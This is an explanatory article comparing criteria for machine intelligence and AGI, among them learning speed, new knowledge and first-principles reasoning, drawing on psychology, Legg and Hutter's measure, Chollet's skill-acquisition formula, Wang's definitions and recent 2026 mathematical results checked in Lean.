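# What intelligence means for machines: learning speed, new knowledge and first-principles reasoning as criteria

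## Background: one word, several questions

Whether a machine can be intelligent is one of the founding questions of artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers have never agreed on what would settle it. Today people often ask whether a system is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with at least the general intelligence of a human. They may agree on what a system has done and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because they apply different criteria.

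In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of computer code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Kit Yates wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that AI had now overtaken people in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof. De Toffoli and Duede went further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something has to give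 people insight to count as a proof.

Three criteria recur in such arguments. Under the criterion of learning speed, a system is intelligent to the extent that it gains new skill from little built-in knowledge and little practice. Under the criterion of new knowledge, it is intelligent if it creates knowledge that others can learn. Under the criterion of first-principles reasoning, it is intelligent if it can reach conclusions from basic premises instead of from precedent. The Riemann proof is weak evidence of learning speed, since Claude had trained on a vast body of text beforehand and Alpöge then guided it through months of repeated work, as Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. It certainly adds a theorem to mathematics, though how much anyone can learn from it is a separate matter. And while every line follows from axioms, the argument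 also relies on decades of published number theory, so it is not obvious whether it counts as reasoning from first principles. (Many definitions of AGI use none of these criteria, and go by the range of tasks a system can perform.)

### What the debate borrows from psychology

Psychologists have spent more than a century on the same word, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Early in the twentieth century Charles Spearman noticed that pupils with high marks in one school subject tended to have high marks in the others, an observation that *High-performing teams* traces through to the idea of a "general mental energy". Spearman's explanation was that every mental task draws on a general factor, *g*, and on a specific factor peculiar to that task. In its simplest form, the score of person *i* on test *j* is

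score = *a*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *s*ᵢⱼ

where *g*ᵢ is the person's general ability, *s*ᵢⱼ is the specific part, and the loading *a*ⱼ measures how heavily the test depends on *g*. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. In practice *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given cognitive test.

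According to *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, Louis Thurstone rejected the single factor and proposed seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, memory and inductive reasoning. Sources differ on where the dispute stands now. *Binet's Error* describes nearly a century of argument over whether *g* is real or a product of the statistics, whereas *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* calls its existence largely undisputed. Part of the disagreement may be over what "existence" means. The correlations between test scores are among the most solid findings in psychology, but they do not show what causes them. The same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small, separate processes and any two tests shared some of them.

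*g* describes how people differ from one another. Pupils with high marks in botany also tend to have high marks in music, so one mark helps to predict the other. These abilities need not go together in a computer program, which may excel at one task and fail at another that every child can do. We can therefore infer less about a language model from an IQ score than we can about a person from the same score. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, says the press's habit of giving AI systems IQ tests and college entrance exams misleads the public.

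A second borrowed distinction is between thinking and knowing. Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into fluid intelligence, the reasoning a person needs in new circumstances, and crystallised intelligence, which is accessible knowledge and the ability to add to it by familiar methods. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, uses the correspondence of the time to show that Cattell took over and renamed two types of intelligence that Donald Hebb had already described, though Cattell usually gets the credit. Cattell held that babies are born with fluid ability and form their crystallised intelligence by applying that ability to the world. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* describes a later refinement by Kvist and Gustafsson, that this process depends on social and economic background because children from better-off homes get more opportunities to learn.

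If two children have equal fluid ability but one has had far more teaching, a test of knowledge will rank them differently because of the teaching. The same problem affects any test of skill, meaning how well someone or something performs a given task now, however it came to do so. Suppose two people are equally skilled at chess, one after ten years of coaching and the other after six months of casual games. Most of us would say the second has more talent for chess. To compare their talent, we need to know their priors (what each knew, or had built in, before starting) and their experience (the practice each used while learning). The AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of machine intelligence on this distinction between having a skill and being efficient at acquiring skills.

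Ordinary definitions of human intelligence tend to combine these things. *Intelligence as a Developing Function* quotes the American Psychological Association's 1995 definition, which covers understanding complex ideas, adapting to the environment, learning from experience, reasoning, and overcoming obstacles by thought. The definition includes learning and reasoning but does not explicitly mention creating new knowledge. Combining these abilities causes little trouble when describing people, because people who are strong in one tend to be strong in the others. It causes more trouble when a machine has some of the abilities and lacks others.

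### How a language model learns

Most systems in the current debate are built around a large language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Training starts with pretraining. Developers run the network over trillions of tokens from web pages, books and computer code. At each position *t* the network assigns a probability *p* to the token *x*ₜ that actually comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

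−Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

A token that the network gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to this sum, and a token that it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. To lower the total, the network has to learn grammar, facts, styles of argument and anything else that helps with prediction. It is trained on far more text than a person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for eighty years would read about 3.5 billion words.

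Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader might be a second model that imitates human preferences, a set of software tests, or a program that checks mathematical proofs. This kind of training is closer to practice than to reading, and a model can use it to find methods that appear in none of its training texts.

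Both stages change the weights. In ordinary use afterwards the weights stay fixed, but the model can learn from its prompt or the current session, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a prompt explains that in an invented language the plural of "blick" is "blickor" and the plural of "dax" is "daxor". A capable model will give "wugor" as the plural of "wug", although the language was not in its training data. This learning disappears when the session ends unless someone saves the session's text or uses it for further training.

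Two later developments have extended in-context learning. First, developers now train models to reason at length before answering. The model writes out intermediate steps and draws on them in later ones, so it can use much more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. Second, developers build agents, which are models that use tools in a loop. The model issues a command, such as to run a program or search a database, then software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches a set limit. An agent can try something, see it fail and adjust without any change to its weights.

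"How fast does it learn?" is at least two questions. In training, a model learns slowly by human standards, since it needs far more text than any person ever reads. Within a session, it may pick up a rule from two examples. How it compares with people depends on whether pretraining counts as experience, of which the model has had an enormous amount, or as something like the inheritance a baby starts with, in which case the examples in the session are what count. Cattell's scheme doesn't settle this, because it describes babies who begin with fluid ability and use it to acquire knowledge, whereas a language model gets its knowledge and its ability to learn in context from the same training.

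### What Lean checks

Much of the recent evidence comes from mathematics, and much of that depends on Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs for a computer to check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. New proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

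Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. The AI worked far faster, but the 11 days don't measure how fast it learns, because they leave out everything it learned beforehand.

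A program called the kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step obeys the rules. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. This is a practical concern, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including this kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so anyone can check a proof with several separately written programs. One of them has a proof of consistency, which assumes that the set theory behind that proof is itself consistent.

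With those safeguards, mistakes are more likely to be in the statement of a theorem than in its proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem as *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will pass. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Sometimes the code covers less than the paper. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had never claimed that it did).

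Once people have checked the statement and the kernels have accepted the proof, there is little doubt that the theorem is true. Other methods are needed to determine how the system found the proof, whether the proof contains a new idea, and whether anyone can learn from it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No experiment can show that a definition of intelligence is correct. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose method Chen draws on, thought we should ask whether a definition of a vague everyday concept is satisfactory, since it makes little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong. He had four tests: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness for science, and simplicity. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but would fail the similarity test. Some departure from ordinary use is acceptable if it makes the concept more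 useful, as it did when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish.

Chen applies these tests to six definitions, including learning efficiency, and favours a single universal one based on the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. In his own best-known case, however, Carnap concluded that "probability" covered two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept took in both. Scholars who had been attacking each other's definitions were often defining different things. It seems quite possible that "intelligence" is in the same position, and that some of the quarrel over machines would go away if people said which concept they meant.

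Controlled experiments help once a criterion is fixed. An experimenter can choose a task that is new to the system, decide how many examples it gets, and give people the same task under the same conditions. The experimenter can then tell what caused a difference in results. But such tasks are usually small and artificial, so success may not carry over to anything else. Another problem is leakage. If the answer is already in the training data or the prompt, a test of learning or reasoning becomes a test of memory. Outside researchers can rarely rule this out, because companies seldom publish their training data.

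That problem affects discoveries less. If nobody had proved a theorem before, the system cannot have copied the proof, though it may have found most of the pieces in print. A discovery also shows what a system can do on a problem that people cared about before any AI attempted it. But there is no control group, and it is often hard to tell how much of the work the human partners did, how much computing it took, or how many similar attempts failed. How others later use a discovery is better evidence that they can learn something from it, but that evidence can take years to emerge.

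Experts can judge things that no test measures, such as whether an argument is elegant or merely long, but their verdicts depend on which criterion they choose as well as how they read the facts. Yates wrote about the same 17 million lines of code as De Toffoli and Duede, and they differed chiefly over what a proof is for. An expert's verdict on whether a system is intelligent is therefore hard to use unless the expert also explains what would have changed it. Experts may also have a stake in the answer, since some work for the companies that sell these systems and others belong to professions that the systems may displace.

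## Definitions by range of performance

Most definitions of machine intelligence are based on what a system can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. They differ on which tasks count and whom the system has to match. Learning speed, new knowledge and first-principles reasoning are criteria proposed to replace or correct these definitions.

### Passing for human

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began by asking whether machines can think, but almost immediately replaced that question with one about a game. He thought defining "think" by how people use the word would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would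 be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later researchers simplified this into the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person.

Machines can now pass the Turing test. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants talked for five minutes with either a human or a machine. They took GPT-4 for a human 54 percent of the time, real people 67 percent, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 22 percent. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a harder version in which each participant talked with a person and a machine at the same time and had to pick the human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it over the real person 73 percent of the time. They picked GPT-4o, the baseline, 21 percent of the time and ELIZA 23 percent.

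The last two numbers count against the test, because GPT-4o and ELIZA did about equally well even though only GPT-4o can write code and explain chemistry. Jones and Bergen concluded from the 2024 participants' strategies and reasoning that style and social or emotional cues mattered more than intelligence in the traditional sense. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, write that the test often shows how easy it is to fool people, but they agree with Turing that we should ask what a machine can do before we ask whether it thinks.

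### Success across all environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on human judges at all. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed some 70 informal definitions and concluded that intelligence is, roughly, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this into a formula. An agent π and an environment μ take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's universal intelligence is

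Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

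Legg and Hutter weight the environments because there are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally. The weights are also meant to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. A test-taker who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

Suppose there were only two environments, each with a total reward of 1 for perfect play. In the first, the agent earns reward whenever it switches between "up" and "down". This takes 4 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/16. The second is chess, which takes 10 bits and so has a weight of 1/1,024. (The bit counts are invented, and real chess would need many more.) A computer that can only play chess earns 0 in the first and 1 in the second, for a weighted score of about 0.001. A crude learner that tracks which recent actions brought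 reward might earn 0.9 in the first and 0 in the second, for a score of about 0.056. By this measure, the crude learner is more than fifty times as intelligent. Legg and Hutter reach a similar conclusion about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it could not exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

This measure counts learning only through the rewards it brings. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that immediately finds a reward of 0.9 per turn, and another that explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. The formula has no term for what an agent knew at the start. If a programmer wrote the switching strategy into Deep Blue, its score would rise exactly as much as if it had learned the strategy itself.

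No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate a real system's score, and any test must use a finite sample of environments. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the weights heavily favour the simplest problems, as the example above shows. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of reference computer to make little difference among reasonable machines, but a ten-bit change in K would change an environment's weight about a thousandfold. They are also unsure that people would score well, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

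### Valuable work and skilled adults

Companies and governments need a definition they can apply. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues credit this definition with ignoring how a system works and using economic value as a measure. But some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. A system might also earn nothing from a job it can do because the law forbids it to do that job. It is unclear whether physical work counts, though Morris and colleagues infer that it doesn't, since OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

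The definition gained legal weight through OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor. The Decoder relayed a report that the contract tied AGI to returns of about $100 billion for early investors. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reply that narrow products such as the iPhone can also earn billions. At first OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, but Fortune (2025) reported that a new agreement in October 2025 would require an independent panel of experts to verify the claim. One clause would have ended Microsoft's rights to the technology once OpenAI reached AGI, but Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that it appeared to lapse in April 2026.

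Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in place of a single threshold. It rates a system's performance (how well it does a task) and its generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do that well). An "Emerging" system is at least equal to an unskilled person. The thresholds for "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" are the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example of a Virtuoso but narrow system. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging AGI. They thought most earlier definitions of AGI corresponded to the Competent level, and OpenAI's to Virtuoso.

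The comparison group matters a lot. To count as Competent at writing English, a system must match the median fluent, literate adult, which is a higher bar than the median of everyone. The tasks matter at least as much, and Morris and colleagues did not specify them. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* pointed out that they also did not say how many tasks a system must master before it stops being narrow.

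*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by another Google DeepMind group with some of the same members, begins to fill this gap. It lists ten faculties, including learning, memory and reasoning, and proposes to test each with private tasks that systems cannot have seen. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. So far the group has published only profiles of hypothetical systems. The group says that good tests are particularly scarce for learning, attention, social cognition and the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

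### Matching a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They scored real models on ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's work on fluid and crystallised intelligence. Each ability counts for 10 percentage points, and a total of 100 percent means AGI.

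| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability consists of narrower ones that are scored separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, but half marks for induction. There is no fixed set of questions. Anyone can give a model tasks of the kind described and judge the results, so two graders may disagree.

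These scores are too old to be a good guide to what models can do at the end of 2026. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the original table in November.

The total can mislead even for the models it describes. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 percent with a zero for long-term memory storage, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the simple average with a measure that penalises uneven scores, which puts GPT-5 at about 24 percent. The result depends heavily on the kind of average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero because one of its scores is zero.

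That zero is for long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the ability to keep learning new information. Example tasks include recalling a shopping list from an earlier conversation and formatting a balance sheet according to a rule discussed that week. GPT-5 could use such information within a session but did not have it in the next one, which they compare to amnesia. A person with severe amnesia might learn a card game in an afternoon and forget it by the next morning, so the score measures whether a system keeps what it learns and shows little about how fast it learns. The item closest to learning speed is "adaptation", which requires the system to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its attempts. GPT-5 failed it, but it is worth only one point in a hundred.

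Developers can work around a model's lack of memory by giving it very long prompts or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "contortions" that hide a weakness, and say that long prompts are expensive and fail when a task builds up weeks of material. They suggest adding a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights. This seems odd for a definition based on performance, since a system that reliably recalls a shopping list by looking it up performs the task even if its weights stay the same. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its tools. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent.

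The problem remained after GPT-5. The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says that OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games as it played, but that this learning "dies with the run".

### Performance bought with training data

The main objection to all these definitions is that a developer can raise a system's performance by adding training data. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that tests such as the bar exam cannot distinguish an AI that recites its training data from one that learns flexibly. A pass on such a test, like an IQ score, is therefore weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person.

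Cheating or accidental leakage can inflate test scores. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes train on data very close to the test, and advise evaluators to rephrase the questions. Keeping questions private also helps. But even without leakage, a model that has practised on a million algebra problems can gain a real ability to solve new ones, and its score still doesn't show how it would handle a kind of task its developers hadn't prepared it for. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns instead. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that Chollet, Morris and Hendrycks are measuring different things, so they are not giving rival estimates of one quantity.

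Defenders of performance-based definitions reply that users care about performance. Someone who needs a contract translated cares whether the translation is right, not how many contracts the system saw in training. People don't think less of a surgeon's skill because it took years of practice. Morris and colleagues add that what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and more important for judging its effects. Outsiders can also test performance without knowing what went into training.

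This reply is convincing for tasks that people can list in advance. It is weaker for a system that has to act on its own for weeks, because the system will meet situations that nobody listed, and its record on familiar tasks may not carry over to them. Morris and colleagues partly concede this by treating the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality, but they do not discount the other skills for the amount of training behind them.

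### Moving goalposts

People impressed by current systems often complain that sceptics change the definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* traces this complaint to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that we dismiss a task as mechanical once machines can do it, to keep people special. Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of thought after Deep Blue's victory. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the result barely made the news.

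Changing the test is sometimes justified. People valued chess as a sign of intelligence because they assumed that playing it well took general ability, and Deep Blue showed that it doesn't. Legg and Hutter note that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. The complaint about changing tests has more force against critics who never say what would satisfy them, or who add requirements once a system has met the old ones.

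A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard these cases can be to tell apart. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, referring to GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, answered that Huang had offered no evidence and no definition. Forrester then accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had switched from the definition he helped write to ten requirements from a bet, several of which sounded more like superintelligence. Forrester had at least published its own criteria a year earlier, but its first stage of AGI only has to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which gives up most of what the word "general" was meant to add. Aguilera Briones points out that whoever sets the definition also decides when a company can announce success, which can affect valuations and regulation.

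Definitions of AGI have become easier to meet in some ways, as well as harder in others. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, play office politics and grease a car. According to Mitchell, in Scientific American's 2024 article on AGI, common definitions dropped physical tasks when it became clear that machines would keep struggling with them, and AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A system could score 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale without being able to do physical tasks such as greasing a car.

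## Intelligence as speed of learning

If developers can raise a machine's score by training it for longer, one remedy is to measure the score relative to the amount of training. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) takes roughly this approach, defining a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks go beyond that practice. The basic idea is older than AI. Chen quotes the psychologist H. Woodrow, who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". ARC Prize, the foundation that runs contests based on Chollet's work, defines AGI as a system that can match people's learning efficiency.

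The winning systems in ARC Prize's 2025 contest gained their skill from large amounts of training data. People can solve each of the contest's visual puzzles from a few examples, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winners needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to solve 24 percent of the puzzles.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet distinguishes a learning system from the "skill program" it produces, which then performs the task. When engineers write a chess program by hand, the program has the skill, but the intelligence behind it is the engineers'. The formula applies to the learning system. If the system reaches a chosen level of skill on every task, its intelligence is

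I = average over tasks T of [ *w*(T) × θ(T) × Σ *p*(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The scope is the set of tasks T on which we want to judge the system. For each task, θ(T) is the chosen skill level, and *w*(T) is the value we place on the task, which also puts different tasks on a common scale. Each C is a curriculum, a possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and *p*(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula.

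The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's formula did. Let S be the shortest program that performs the task at the chosen level. K(S) is its length in bits, and K(S | x) is the number of bits still needed to write S given x.

- P, for priors, is the share of S that the system has at the start: [K(S) − K(S | starting system)] / K(S).
- E, for experience, is the relevant information that the system receives in training. Each batch of data adds the number of bits by which it reduces what the system still lacks, divided by K(S).
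- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of S that neither the starting system nor the training accounts for: K(S | starting system, training solution) / K(S). The training solution is the shortest program that performs as well as possible on the situations in the curriculum.

Suppose S is 1,000 bits long. One system has 200 of those bits built in, gets 300 from training, and has to bridge the remaining 500 by generalising. Ignoring the weights, it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. Another has 100 built in, gets 100 from training and bridges 800, so it scores 0.8 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 4. (These numbers are invented.)

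Only relevant information counts, so reading *Moby-Dick* adds nothing to a chess player's priors for chess. Memorising scores zero, because if the training situations already cover everything in the test, the training solution passes the test and the generalisation difficulty (GD) is zero.

The formula has no term for time, energy or computing power, though Chollet mentions that one could include these other kinds of efficiency. "Learning speed" therefore describes what it measures only loosely. A system that spends a week on three examples scores the same as one that spends a second on them, if both reach the same level. Vahdati and colleagues note that ARC Prize now treats the cost of computing as part of the result.

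### A simplified example

The effect of prior knowledge is easier to see in a simplified version of the formula, where the score is difficulty / (priors + experience), in arbitrary units. Suppose three systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.8.

| System | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 38 | 0.8 / 40 = 0.02 |
| C | 38 | 2 | 0.8 / 40 = 0.02 |

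Someone who watched only the practice would think C as quick as A, because each needed 2 units. But C scores the same as B, because it already had most of the knowledge that B had to acquire. (In the full formula B and C would fall even further behind A, since more knowledge or practice also leaves less to generalise.)

The computer scientist Pei Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar point with calculus. If S(t) is a system's skill at time t, intelligence is closer to the rate of change S′(t), and we cannot work out the rate from a later score unless we also know the starting score. Wang thinks this matters less when comparing people because they start with fairly similar abilities, so those who end up more skilled have usually learned faster, whereas computers can start at any level of skill. The original IQ was also a kind of rate,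 because it divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age. A ten-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120.

Wang therefore recommends dynamic testing, which measures how quickly a score rises with practice. This would expose C if its prior knowledge raised its first score, but prior knowledge may not show until practice begins. Before learning the rules of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, a chess master and a complete beginner would both score zero. The master would then improve much faster. A dynamic test would attribute the whole difference to learning ability, while Chollet's P would include whatever the master's knowledge of chess contributes to shogi.

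### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) had earlier defined intelligence differently, as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". In ordinary computing, by contrast, a programmer supplies a procedure and the machine repeats it, always giving the same answer to the same input. People often have to act when they don't know such a procedure or don't have time to carry it out.

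Wang makes this more precise with three requirements. The system must be finite, so it has to ration its memory and processing. It must work in real time, where new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may come too late to be useful. And it must be open to any input or task, including input that conflicts with its beliefs and tasks that exceed its skills. Chollet's formula accounts for limited knowledge but not for limited time.

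On this view, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as instinct in animals. Instinct is simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and neither instinct nor intelligence helps in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence is useful in environments that change, but slowly enough for the past to be some guide.

Wang also counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation, whether or not it succeeds. A farmer who plants earlier after five warm springs has adapted, even if frost kills the crop in the sixth. This view has some appeal because no learner can guarantee that the future will resemble the past. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) accept much of the definition but want success at tasks to count for slightly more. Chollet's formula meets this requirement, because a system gets credit only if it reaches the required level.

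A chatbot with fixed weights is hard to classify in Wang's scheme. In Wang's terms, a system that returns to the same initial state after every run is doing computation, however well it performs, and standard machine learning improves a system for a while and then stops. Within a session, though, a chatbot may adapt to tasks that nobody planned for. That adaptation doesn't carry over to later sessions unless its developers retrain it or let it keep notes.

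### Speed without generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and a colleague (2026) keep the emphasis on learning but reject the "general" in AGI. A system has Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence if it can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure this by how quickly the system acquires new skills rather than by what it can already do, because the list of skills to test would be endless.

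In their case against generality, Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that humans are specialists who adapt very well within the range of tasks that mattered to their evolution. We call the chess champion Magnus Carlsen good at chess because we compare him with other people, but ordinary software beats him easily. Bats also navigate by echoes far better than people do. They then cite a mathematical result, the "No Free Lunch" theorem, that no single learning method is best for every problem. They also argue that because resources are limited, a system that has to cover more tasks can spend less energy on each.

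Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said the brain is general because, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

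That seems right about people, but it is a weaker argument for specialised machines. The No Free Lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including vast numbers with no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. Experiments are needed to find out how many tasks one system can learn before they interfere with each other.

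They describe their definition as closest to Chollet's, apart from the word "general" and Chollet's view that we should compare machines specifically with people. Unlike his, their measure makes no deduction for prior knowledge, and this difference matters more in practice. They recommend giving systems a great deal of prior knowledge through training on unlabelled data and world models, which are internal simulations used for planning. By their measure, C would tie with A in the simplified example.

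Which approach is better depends on why we are asking. A hospital that needs a system to learn its booking procedure by Friday has no reason to prefer A to C, but the difference matters to someone predicting how each would cope in a field where C's knowledge is useless.

Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and say the choice of definition hardly affects their argument. But a system may learn chemistry quickly and carpentry slowly, so its overall speed depends on which tasks count as useful and how much weight each one gets. They criticise other definitions for lacking a clear metric, and theirs will lack one too until someone specifies the tasks and weights. They also play down comparisons with people, although testers would need such comparisons to find out whether a system had surpassed people.

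### Counting what a system already knows

To apply Chollet's definition to a language model, we would have to quantify what the model knew before the test. Whether we count pretraining as priors or as experience makes less difference than it seems, because both are in the denominator, which is why B and C tie. Counting it as experience can only lower the score. The trained weights contain only what the network retained, while E counts relevant information every time the network receives it, including repeats of things it failed to absorb earlier.

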